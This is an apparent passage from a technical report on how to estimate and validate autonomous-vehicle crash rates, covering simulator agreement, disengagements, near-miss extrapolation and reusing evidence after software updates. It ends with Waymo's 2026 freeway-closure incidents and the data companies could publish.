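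*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compares results from 592 scenarios run in both a quick simulator and a detailed one. For the driving system Autoware Mini, the detailed simulator modelled the laser sensor and the car's physics, while the quick one gave the software the exact position of every object and used a simple formula for the car's motion. The other system tested, FrenetiX, plans a car's path on a motorway.

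The two simulators agreed on 78.5% of the scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Nearly all of this agreement was on passes, and only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both simulators.

| | Autoware Mini | FrenetiX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenarios on which the simulators agreed | 78.5% | 62.3% |
| Agreement expected by chance | about 77% | about 67% |
| When at least one simulator reported a failure, how often both did | about 7% | about 4% |

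The second row shows how often two simulators with the same failure rates would agree if their results were unrelated. It comes from percentages in a footnote, which appears to swap the names of the two systems. By this measure, the quick simulator's results are almost no help in predicting the detailed simulator's.

The quick simulator missed many failures. Sorokin and colleagues state in a footnote that it missed failures more often than it raised false alarms, but the same footnote implies the opposite. They trained a model to predict when the two simulators would agree, and used the quick one only when the model predicted agreement. When they later checked a sample of the tests that had passed in the quick simulator, 20% of the emergency-braking tests and 16% of the FrenetiX tests failed in the detailed one.

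The method still found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone found in the same time. It works well as a search for faults, because the detailed simulator can check each reported failure. But a safety case also has to rely on the reported passes, most of which nobody checks.

This study uses another simulator as its reference, so the figures do not show how well either simulator matches a real car. Some of the scenarios also came from a search for dangerous cases. The simulators would probably agree more often in ordinary traffic, mainly because more scenarios would pass in both.

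Combining simulators may improve prediction. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, tested lane-keeping software in two general-purpose simulators and gave priority to failures that appeared in both. Together the simulators predicted failures better than either did alone, but the failures they predicted were again simulated, this time in a virtual copy of a small car. Two simulators can also share a mistake, such as modelling pedestrians who never hesitate, and matching results would then give false confidence.

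### Disengagements as an upper limit on crashes

Many of the failures in these simulations were not collisions. In the emergency-braking tests, the vehicle failed if it came within a metre of the pedestrian while moving. This is a surrogate measure, a frequent and easily recorded event used in place of a rare harm. Disengagements are the best-known surrogate on real roads.

The Adelard report's example claim of at most 89 crashes per million miles comes from counting each of 110 disengagements, in about 1.4 million miles, as a crash. If the true average over that distance were 129, a count of 110 or fewer would occur only 5% of the time, so 129 is the upper limit at 95% confidence. Dividing by the distance gives:

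129 ÷ 1.45 million miles ≈ 89 per million miles

The published 89 fits a distance of 1.45 million miles, while exactly 1.4 million would give 92.

The number of logged disengagements is a valid upper limit on the crashes the vehicle would have had on its own if every such crash appears in the log as a disengagement. This condition fails if a safety driver doesn't notice a danger or if the company leaves some disengagements out. Engineers can partly correct for dangers the driver missed by adding any actual crashes to the count.

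Even when the limit is valid, it is too high to be of much use. The report's two crash rates for human drivers are 2 and 4.7 per million miles, and the limit is 44 times the first and 19 times the second. More driving would barely lower the limit, because it cannot fall below the disengagement rate of about 76 per million miles.

To get a lower figure, an analyst has to estimate how many disengagements prevented a crash. Bloomfield and colleagues mention simulations by Google and Waymo in which about one in five manual disengagements would have ended in a collision. Applying that share to all the disengagements gives:

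89 × 0.2 ≈ 18 crashes per million miles

That is still four to nine times the human rate, and it is no longer a guaranteed limit. The one-in-five figure covers only disengagements by the driver, and Bloomfield and colleagues say it is less clear how to treat those the system starts. The figure also comes from simulation, so using it means assuming that simulated crashes predict real ones.

Per million miles, driverless Waymo cars were later involved in 1.28 crashes that were, or may have been, serious enough to report to the police. The cars, software and roads were different, so this does not prove the estimate of 18 wrong, but it shows how far a disengagement rate can be from the figure a regulator wants.

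### Replaying what the driver prevented

The one-in-five estimate comes from *counterfactual replay*, which uses simulation to work out what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. Engineers use the recording of a disengagement to rebuild the scene in a simulator. They run it up to the moment the driver took over, then let the driving software continue. If the simulated vehicle hits something, they count the disengagement as a prevented crash.

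The difficult part is deciding what other road users would have done. In the recording, a pedestrian may have kept walking because the vehicle braked. If the simulated vehicle does not brake, the pedestrian might jump back, freeze or not notice. Engineers therefore run each scene many times with different reactions to estimate the chance of a collision.

Suppose the operator of the delivery vehicle takes over 40 times in a trial. The figures are invented.

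| Takeovers | Chance of a collision if pedestrians react normally | Chance if pedestrians do not react |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Expected collisions | 2 | 6 |

The number of prevented crashes triples when the engineers change their assumption about pedestrians, although the recordings and the driving software stay the same.

Recordings also become less useful as the simulated vehicle moves away from its original path, because its cameras would have captured different images. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues point out that a simulator that matches recorded data perfectly may still be wrong once the vehicle leaves the recorded route. Replay is therefore most reliable for the first second or two after the takeover.

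Engineers could check the replay method on events in which nobody intervened. They would cut the recording of a real crash a few seconds before impact, run the replay from there, and see how often it ends in the same crash. They would do the same with close calls that ended safely. If replay predicted a crash in half of the safe cases, its estimate for disengagements would also be too high.

Public crash reports are a poor source for checking whether simulations predict real crashes. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) began with 2,295 American reports of crashes involving automated vehicles. Of these, 1,911 described what happened, but only 235 involved movements that were easy to reproduce in the simulator. A language model then rewrote the descriptions to suit the simulator, and sometimes replaced a crash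 with a plausible alternative. This is a sensible way to create new tests, but it cannot show whether a simulation predicts the original crash. Researchers would need the companies' own recordings to check that.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses differ in how close they came to a crash, which a simple count doesn't record. Analysts can estimate a crash rate from this information with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from shorter records.

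For every encounter, engineers record the minimum time to collision. They choose a threshold, such as 1.5 seconds, and call anything below it a near miss. A crash is then an extreme near miss in which the time falls to zero. They fit a curve to the near misses and extend it to that point:

chance that a near miss is a crash = (1 + ξ × d ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here d is the distance from the threshold to a crash, in this case 1.5 seconds. The scale σ describes how far below the threshold near misses typically fall. The shape ξ describes how quickly the more extreme ones die out, and when ξ is zero the formula becomes e^(−d/σ). If σ is 0.3 seconds, d ÷ σ is 5, and 1,000 near misses lead to these estimates:

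| Shape ξ | Expected crashes per 1,000 near misses |
| --- | --- |
| −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 1 |
| 0 | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | 17 |

A small change in ξ moves the estimate from no crashes to 17. With 100 near misses, the 95% confidence interval for ξ is about 0.4 wide, which is wider than the range of ξ in the table. With 1,000 near misses, it is about 0.12 wide, still enough to change the estimate severalfold. Raising the threshold to two seconds would provide more near misses, but many of them would be ordinary driving, which is weak evidence about crashes.

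More data can reduce this uncertainty, but the method also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the same events. This is reasonable when a vehicle detects a pedestrian but brakes slightly too late. Its record will contain many small margins, a few tiny ones and, eventually, a collision. But if the camera never detects a person in a wheelchair, the vehicle does not brake at all. The first crash may happen without a series of increasingly close calls, and a curve fitted to the late-braking cases would not predict it.

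A vehicle whose camera misses a person might not record the near miss. If engineers calculate the time to collision from the vehicle's own detections, they can't calculate it for a person the camera missed. They would need data from a separate sensor or a roadside observer.

Near misses therefore predict crashes caused by poor timing better than they predict crashes caused by failing to see something. Engineers need to examine real crashes to tell how large each group is. Published comparisons offer little help so far, since only 12 of the 235 studies report time to collision or a similar measure, and only three report near misses or safety distances.

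### Examples outside driving

Hundreds of American hospitals used a program from the software company Epic to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program did worse in use than Epic's own tests suggested. Epic had reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, measured as the chance that the program gives a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5.

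*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the sepsis prediction program on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan and found an accuracy of 0.63. At the alert threshold examined, the program missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Part of the drop from the developer's figure may come from a different definition of sepsis, much as crash rates depend on what counts as a crash. But a hospital that relied on the developer's figure would have expected far more of the alerts to be correct.

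Test results can also hide a difference between two systems. For example, two general-purpose AI models could have the same score on an index of benchmark results even though one completes far more of a company's everyday tasks. The index alone would give the company no reason to prefer either model.

The sepsis model was less accurate than expected, and the index in the invented example does not show which model is better. A driving simulator could have either problem. Engineers can correct for lower accuracy with a few real tests if the error is steady, but if the simulator does not show which driving system is better, it lacks the information they need.

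### A test that would settle the question

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues call for a shared collection of paired tests that reports all four outcomes: correct warnings, false alarms, false confidence and correct passes. Each pair would use the same software, scenario and rule for passing. The collection would report routine scenarios separately from those the vehicle only just passes or fails, because small simulator errors matter most in these close cases. Researchers would also have to repeat each test, since the same car can behave differently on two runs.

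This would give a direct estimate of false confidence. If the vehicle passed 300 cases in simulation and then repeated them on a track without a failure, the rate of false confidence for that mix of cases would be at most 1%, with 95% confidence. Such a collection would currently be hard to assemble from published work, because 188 of the 235 studies report no public code, data or other material.

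Track tests would still not show whether failures on the track predict crashes in traffic. To find out, a company could use its simulations and near misses to predict the number of injury crashes over a fixed distance in a city. It would give the prediction to a regulator or another independent body before releasing the vehicle there, so that nobody could later adjust the method to fit the result.

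Such a test is already feasible for injury crashes. At Waymo's reported rate of 0.67 per million miles, checking a forecast of 10 crashes would take about 15 million miles. The chance of seeing 16 or more crashes would be about 5% if the forecast was right and about 84% if the true rate was twice the forecast, so the test would probably expose an error that large. The company would have to keep the software largely unchanged over that distance, and it should make forecasts for several cities, because one correct forecast could be luck.

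A useful method would also have to predict crashes better than a simple baseline, such as assuming that the next city will have the same crash rate as the last. Otherwise the simulations and near misses would add no predictive information beyond the crash record.

The same test would take much longer for deaths. Checking a forecast of 10 fatal crash involvements would take about 450 million miles at the human rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles, and more for a safer vehicle.

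## Whether evidence still counts after a software update or a move to a new place

A crash rate describes the software that did the driving, and companies keep changing that software. Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles a month and gets an update every month. If each update resets the count, no version drives more than 5 million miles, and the fleet can never complete the 275 million death-free miles that the zero-failure rule requires. Continuing the count across updates requires an argument that the new version is no worse than the old ones.

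Supporters of the strict view must either discard the miles driven before an update or accept an argument about the update, which is the kind of indirect evidence they wanted to avoid. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires a defensible belief about the new version. Engineers who rely on simulation can rerun thousands of old scenarios on the new software overnight, but the paired tests that justify their corrections were also run on an older version. Those who weigh results by argument need evidence for another side claim, that the update did no harm.

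### Starting again after every change

The simplest answer is to discard the miles driven before the change. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions of use, according to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021).

The rule is based on the assumption that even a small change could affect any part of the system's behaviour. It can be applied without judging how good the update is, so a company can't use a good old record to justify a bad new version. But it also discourages repairs, since a company loses its evidence when it fixes a known fault. Salako and colleagues call the rule "too Draconian". Small changes can make a system much less reliable, but they rarely do, so the old record is still relevant.

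Published crash rates, by contrast, usually combine miles from different software versions as if every version were equally safe. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles, for example, were driven over several years while the software changed.

### Following the trend in disengagements

Analysts use reliability-growth models to estimate how quickly software improves as it changes. They fit a curve to the failures so far and use its slope at the latest point as the current failure rate. Suppose a trial has 100 disengagements in its first 100,000 miles and a total of 200 by 400,000 miles. These figures fit a simple curve in which total disengagements grow with the square root of distance. The average over the trial is one disengagement per 2,000 miles, but the slope at 400,000 miles gives a current rate of one per 4,000 miles. If the trend continues, the rate will be one per 8,000 miles when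 the trial reaches 1.6 million miles.

In their 2019 study of road testing, Zhao and colleagues fitted several such models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements. They compared each model's forecasts with what happened next and used the errors to adjust later forecasts, rather than trusting any one model. They recommend the adjusted forecasts for planning tests, for example to estimate how much more driving a trial will need.

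They do not recommend it for safety claims, because the next update could still make the vehicle worse. Treating disengagements as a measure of safety could also encourage companies to reduce disengagements instead of danger. And once nobody sits at the wheel, there are no driver takeovers to count.

### Carrying over part of the old evidence

An assessor can also keep the old miles but reduce their value according to how sure they are that the change did no harm. Salako and colleagues call this confidence φ and give examples of what could support it:

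- Engineers removed known faults and changed nothing else. Some doubt remains because repairs sometimes introduce new faults.
- Engineers added an independent safety monitor. In principle, the new system can then fail only in situations where the old one also failed.
- The old record comes from harder conditions than the new service, with more of the situations that tend to cause failures.

They suggest setting φ by looking at how often similar changes have made things worse. If one in 20 past updates did, φ is 95%. A record alone would rarely justify 99%, because under the zero-failure rule that would take about 300 updates with none harmful.

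Zhao and colleagues worked out what the old miles are then worth. The assessor is 90% confident (θ) that the old version met a strict engineering goal ε, and wants 95% confidence that the new version is within a looser limit p. The worst case divides the assessor's belief between three possibilities:

- Both versions exactly meet the goal.
- Both versions are just worse than the limit.
- The old version was almost perfect, and the new one is just worse than the limit.

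After *m* clean miles with the old version and *n* with the new one, the weights of these possibilities are:

both good = (φ + θ − 1) × (1 − ε)^(m + n)

both bad = (1 − θ) × (1 − p)^(m + n)

good old, bad new ≈ (1 − φ) × (1 − p)^n

The confidence in the new version is the first weight divided by the sum of all three. The old miles reduce the "both bad" weight, because a bad old version would probably have failed by now. They have practically no effect on the last weight, because an almost perfect old version would have had a clean record anyway, so only new miles can reduce that weight.

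In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. The table shows how many more miles the new version must drive without a death to support the same claim.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse (φ) | Death-free miles the new version needs |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
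| 95% | 73 million |
| 80% | 177 million |

Zhao and colleagues give the 170 million in the bottom row, apparently read from a graph, and the 95% row is calculated with their formula. Even a 1% doubt about the update adds 19 million miles to the requirement. At 80% confidence, the new version needs far more driving than the old one did. Extra miles with the old version would hardly help, because the requirement would never fall below about 160 million miles however far that version had driven.

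More evidence can lead to a harder test because the assessor started with a strong direct belief about the old version but has only an indirect belief about the new one. If the engineers can justify the same 90% belief about the new version directly, starting again without the old record takes 69 million miles. In this example, the old record saves driving only if the assessor is more than about 95% sure that the update did no harm.

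### Expanding a fleet in steps

By these calculations, the claim still requires tens of millions of miles of evidence. Confidence bootstrapping starts with a smaller claim, that a few vehicles will probably get through the next few months without a mishap. If they do, their record justifies a somewhat longer period of operation.

The idea predates robotaxis. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that flight tests cannot show that a new type of aircraft will be safe over its whole lifetime, which can be tens of millions of flights. But they may provide enough confidence for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Operation during those months then provides evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

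Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, provide the mathematics. Let P be the assessor's initial confidence that the vehicle's design has no dangerous faults, and q the chance of a mishap per trip if it does have them. After T trips without a mishap, the chance of F more is:

[P + (1 − P) × (1 − q)^(T + F)] ÷ [P + (1 − P) × (1 − q)^T]

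Because q is unknown, the method uses the value that makes this chance lowest. That value is neither large nor tiny, because a large q would probably have revealed the fault already and a tiny q would hardly matter during the next F trips. The result depends only on P and on the ratio of future to past operation.

| Future operation as a multiple of past operation | P needed for 90% confidence of no mishap | P needed for 95% confidence |
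| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 52% | 72% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% |

In one example, the assessor is 80% confident in the vehicle and accepts a 10% chance of a mishap in each new period. Each vehicle-month without a mishap then justifies three more.

| Month | Vehicles | Clean vehicle-months so far | Further vehicle-months justified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | None from experience |
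| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 onwards | 9 | 13 | 39, or 4.3 months for the whole fleet |

The risk in the first month depends entirely on the assessor's initial belief. Under these assumptions, the total risk over later periods cannot exceed 20%, the assessor's original doubt about the vehicle.

A machine-learned vehicle is never free of faults, so Bishop and colleagues treat a very low accident rate as if it were zero. If the rate is at most one accident per 100 million kilometres and each vehicle drives 10,000 kilometres a month, they consider this approximation acceptable for about the first 100 vehicle-months. The method suits the early stages of a service but cannot justify a fleet of thousands of vehicles.

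Fleet growth also uses up the justified operation faster. If vehicles enter service at a constant rate, the fleet drives three times as many vehicle-months in its second year as in its first. A year of safe driving that justifies three times as many further vehicle-months therefore covers only one more year. A single mishap caused by the vehicle's design destroys all the confidence, because it proves that the design has a dangerous fault.

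An update during the expansion raises the original question again. Bishop and colleagues would count the earlier versions' miles if engineers can show convincingly that the changes did not reduce safety. They left combining the two calculations to later work.

### New places and an empty driver's seat

Moving a vehicle to another city changes how often it meets each kind of situation, even if its software stays the same. Zhao and colleagues' formula also applies to this case, with the old and new cities in place of the old and new software versions.

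Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. They calculate that 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer ones, and that further winter driving adds less and less.

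This example goes from harder conditions to easier ones. A company that expands from sunny streets to snowy ones cannot claim that the new conditions are no harder, so its earlier evidence counts for almost nothing in the calculation. It could still reuse evidence about situations common to both places, such as ordinary junctions on dry days, and collect new evidence for the rest.

Results from different cities suggest caution in applying evidence from one place to another. The IIHS study found that Waymo's cars had crash rates 76% below those of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Anyone applying the Phoenix result to San Francisco would have expected 24% of the human crash rate, but the study found 65%. Some of this gap may come from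 the mismatched human figures for the San Francisco area.

Removing the safety driver also changes the conditions, and "no worse" is hard to believe here because a driver monitoring the vehicle can prevent failures. Suppose the delivery vehicle completes a million miles without a crash while a safety driver watches. By the zero-failure rule, its crash rate with the driver is at most 3 per million miles. If the driver prevents nine in ten of the crashes it would otherwise have, the limit without the driver is 30 per million miles. The nine-in-ten figure is itself an estimate, usually made by replaying the driver's takeovers in simulation.

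California issues separate permits for testing with a driver and testing without one. According to figures from the California State Assembly, 36 companies have the first kind and six have the second. A company that has just removed its drivers could expand in steps, as Bishop and colleagues propose, but it should not count its supervised miles as if they were driverless.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

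On 5 November 2026, three Waymo vehicles drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The DMV called the driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too.

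Waymo had already tried to solve this problem. It paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, and in June it filed a recall, a formal notice of a safety defect, describing more than a dozen entries into closed work zones. In some of these, the cars drove past signs closing the ramp, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo resumed the rides later in the year. The DMV acted in November because the entries had continued despite the earlier restriction and corrective steps, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026).

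Later that month, Waymo issued two more recalls, each for a failure in an unusual situation. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, says they cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes and says the filing contains no final fix.

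Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the Route 101 incident, and calls the episodes "largely isolated incidents". It voluntarily extended the freeway pause beyond California. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, Waymo calls the recalls standard steps in its approach to safety and reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem. It also cites its low rates of injury and serious crashes.

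Those rates and the DMV's finding can both be right. Suppose a car meets ten closed lanes per million miles, enters two of them, and injures somebody in one of every 100 entries (invented figures). The extra injury crashes are:

10 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.02 per million miles

That would raise Waymo's reported rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles to 0.69, a change too small to notice, but road workers would still face a car that ignores one closure in five. The average is even less informative here because Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways.

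Koopman and Wagner describe the general problem in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020). They imagine a company with 10 billion simulated miles, 100 million miles of recorded road data and 10 million miles of road tests, all without an incident. Some events would still be too rare for the company to have studied properly, and a large fleet would encounter some of them in service.

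The November incidents also bear on φ. Waymo had changed its cars to deal with work zones, and some still drove into them. Another repair is also in doubt. On 6 November, the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether a software fix had stopped Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had fully deployed the fix.

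Both cases are good reasons not to assume that a repair has worked, though neither proves that an update made the cars worse or failed to help. Nearly a year of driving had followed the school-bus fix, and people may report such incidents more readily once they are in the news. To judge a repair, an assessor would need to know how many closures and school buses the cars met before and after it.

### The records companies would have to publish

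Annual mileage totals can't show whether evidence survives a change. California's companies drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, by the Assembly's count, but that figure says nothing about whether any particular update helped. Companies would have to publish:

- miles and crashes for each software version, divided by place, type of road, weather and whether a safety driver was present
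- the number of times vehicles met each known hazard, such as a closed lane or a stopped school bus, and how often they failed
- a description of each safety-related update, with a prediction of its effect made before release and the result afterwards

With records separated by software version, analysts could test whether miles driven by earlier versions still count as evidence. At Waymo's reported rate, a version that drives 10 million miles should have about seven injury crashes. If 12 or more crashes triggered an alarm, a version as safe as its predecessors would trigger it about 4% of the time, and one with twice the crash rate about 69% of the time.

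Records of encounters would allow a more direct check of repairs. If a corrected version met 300 closed lanes and entered none, its failure probability would be at most 1% per closure, with 95% confidence. At ten closures per million miles, meeting 300 would take 30 million miles of ordinary driving, so engineers would have to stage most of the closures or seek them out with a safety driver. Waymo's continuing freeway tests, with trained specialists at the wheel, could provide some of this evidence.

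Companies could collect most of these records now. Salako and Muhammad suggest storing the software version and driving conditions with every decision of a safety monitor, so that an analyst could select, for instance, only the decisions made under version 5.2 at junctions with traffic lights on dry days. They cite an American field trial of connected vehicles that recorded sensor data ten times a second alongside video, which analysts later labelled with the road layout, lighting and weather. California's updated rules already include broader data reporting, according to Sierra Daily News.

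The predictions would take longest to become useful. A company that released one safety-related update a month would need more than eight years to record 100. Several companies reporting in the same format could reach that number sooner, but an assessor would then have to argue that one company's updates are a fair guide to another's.
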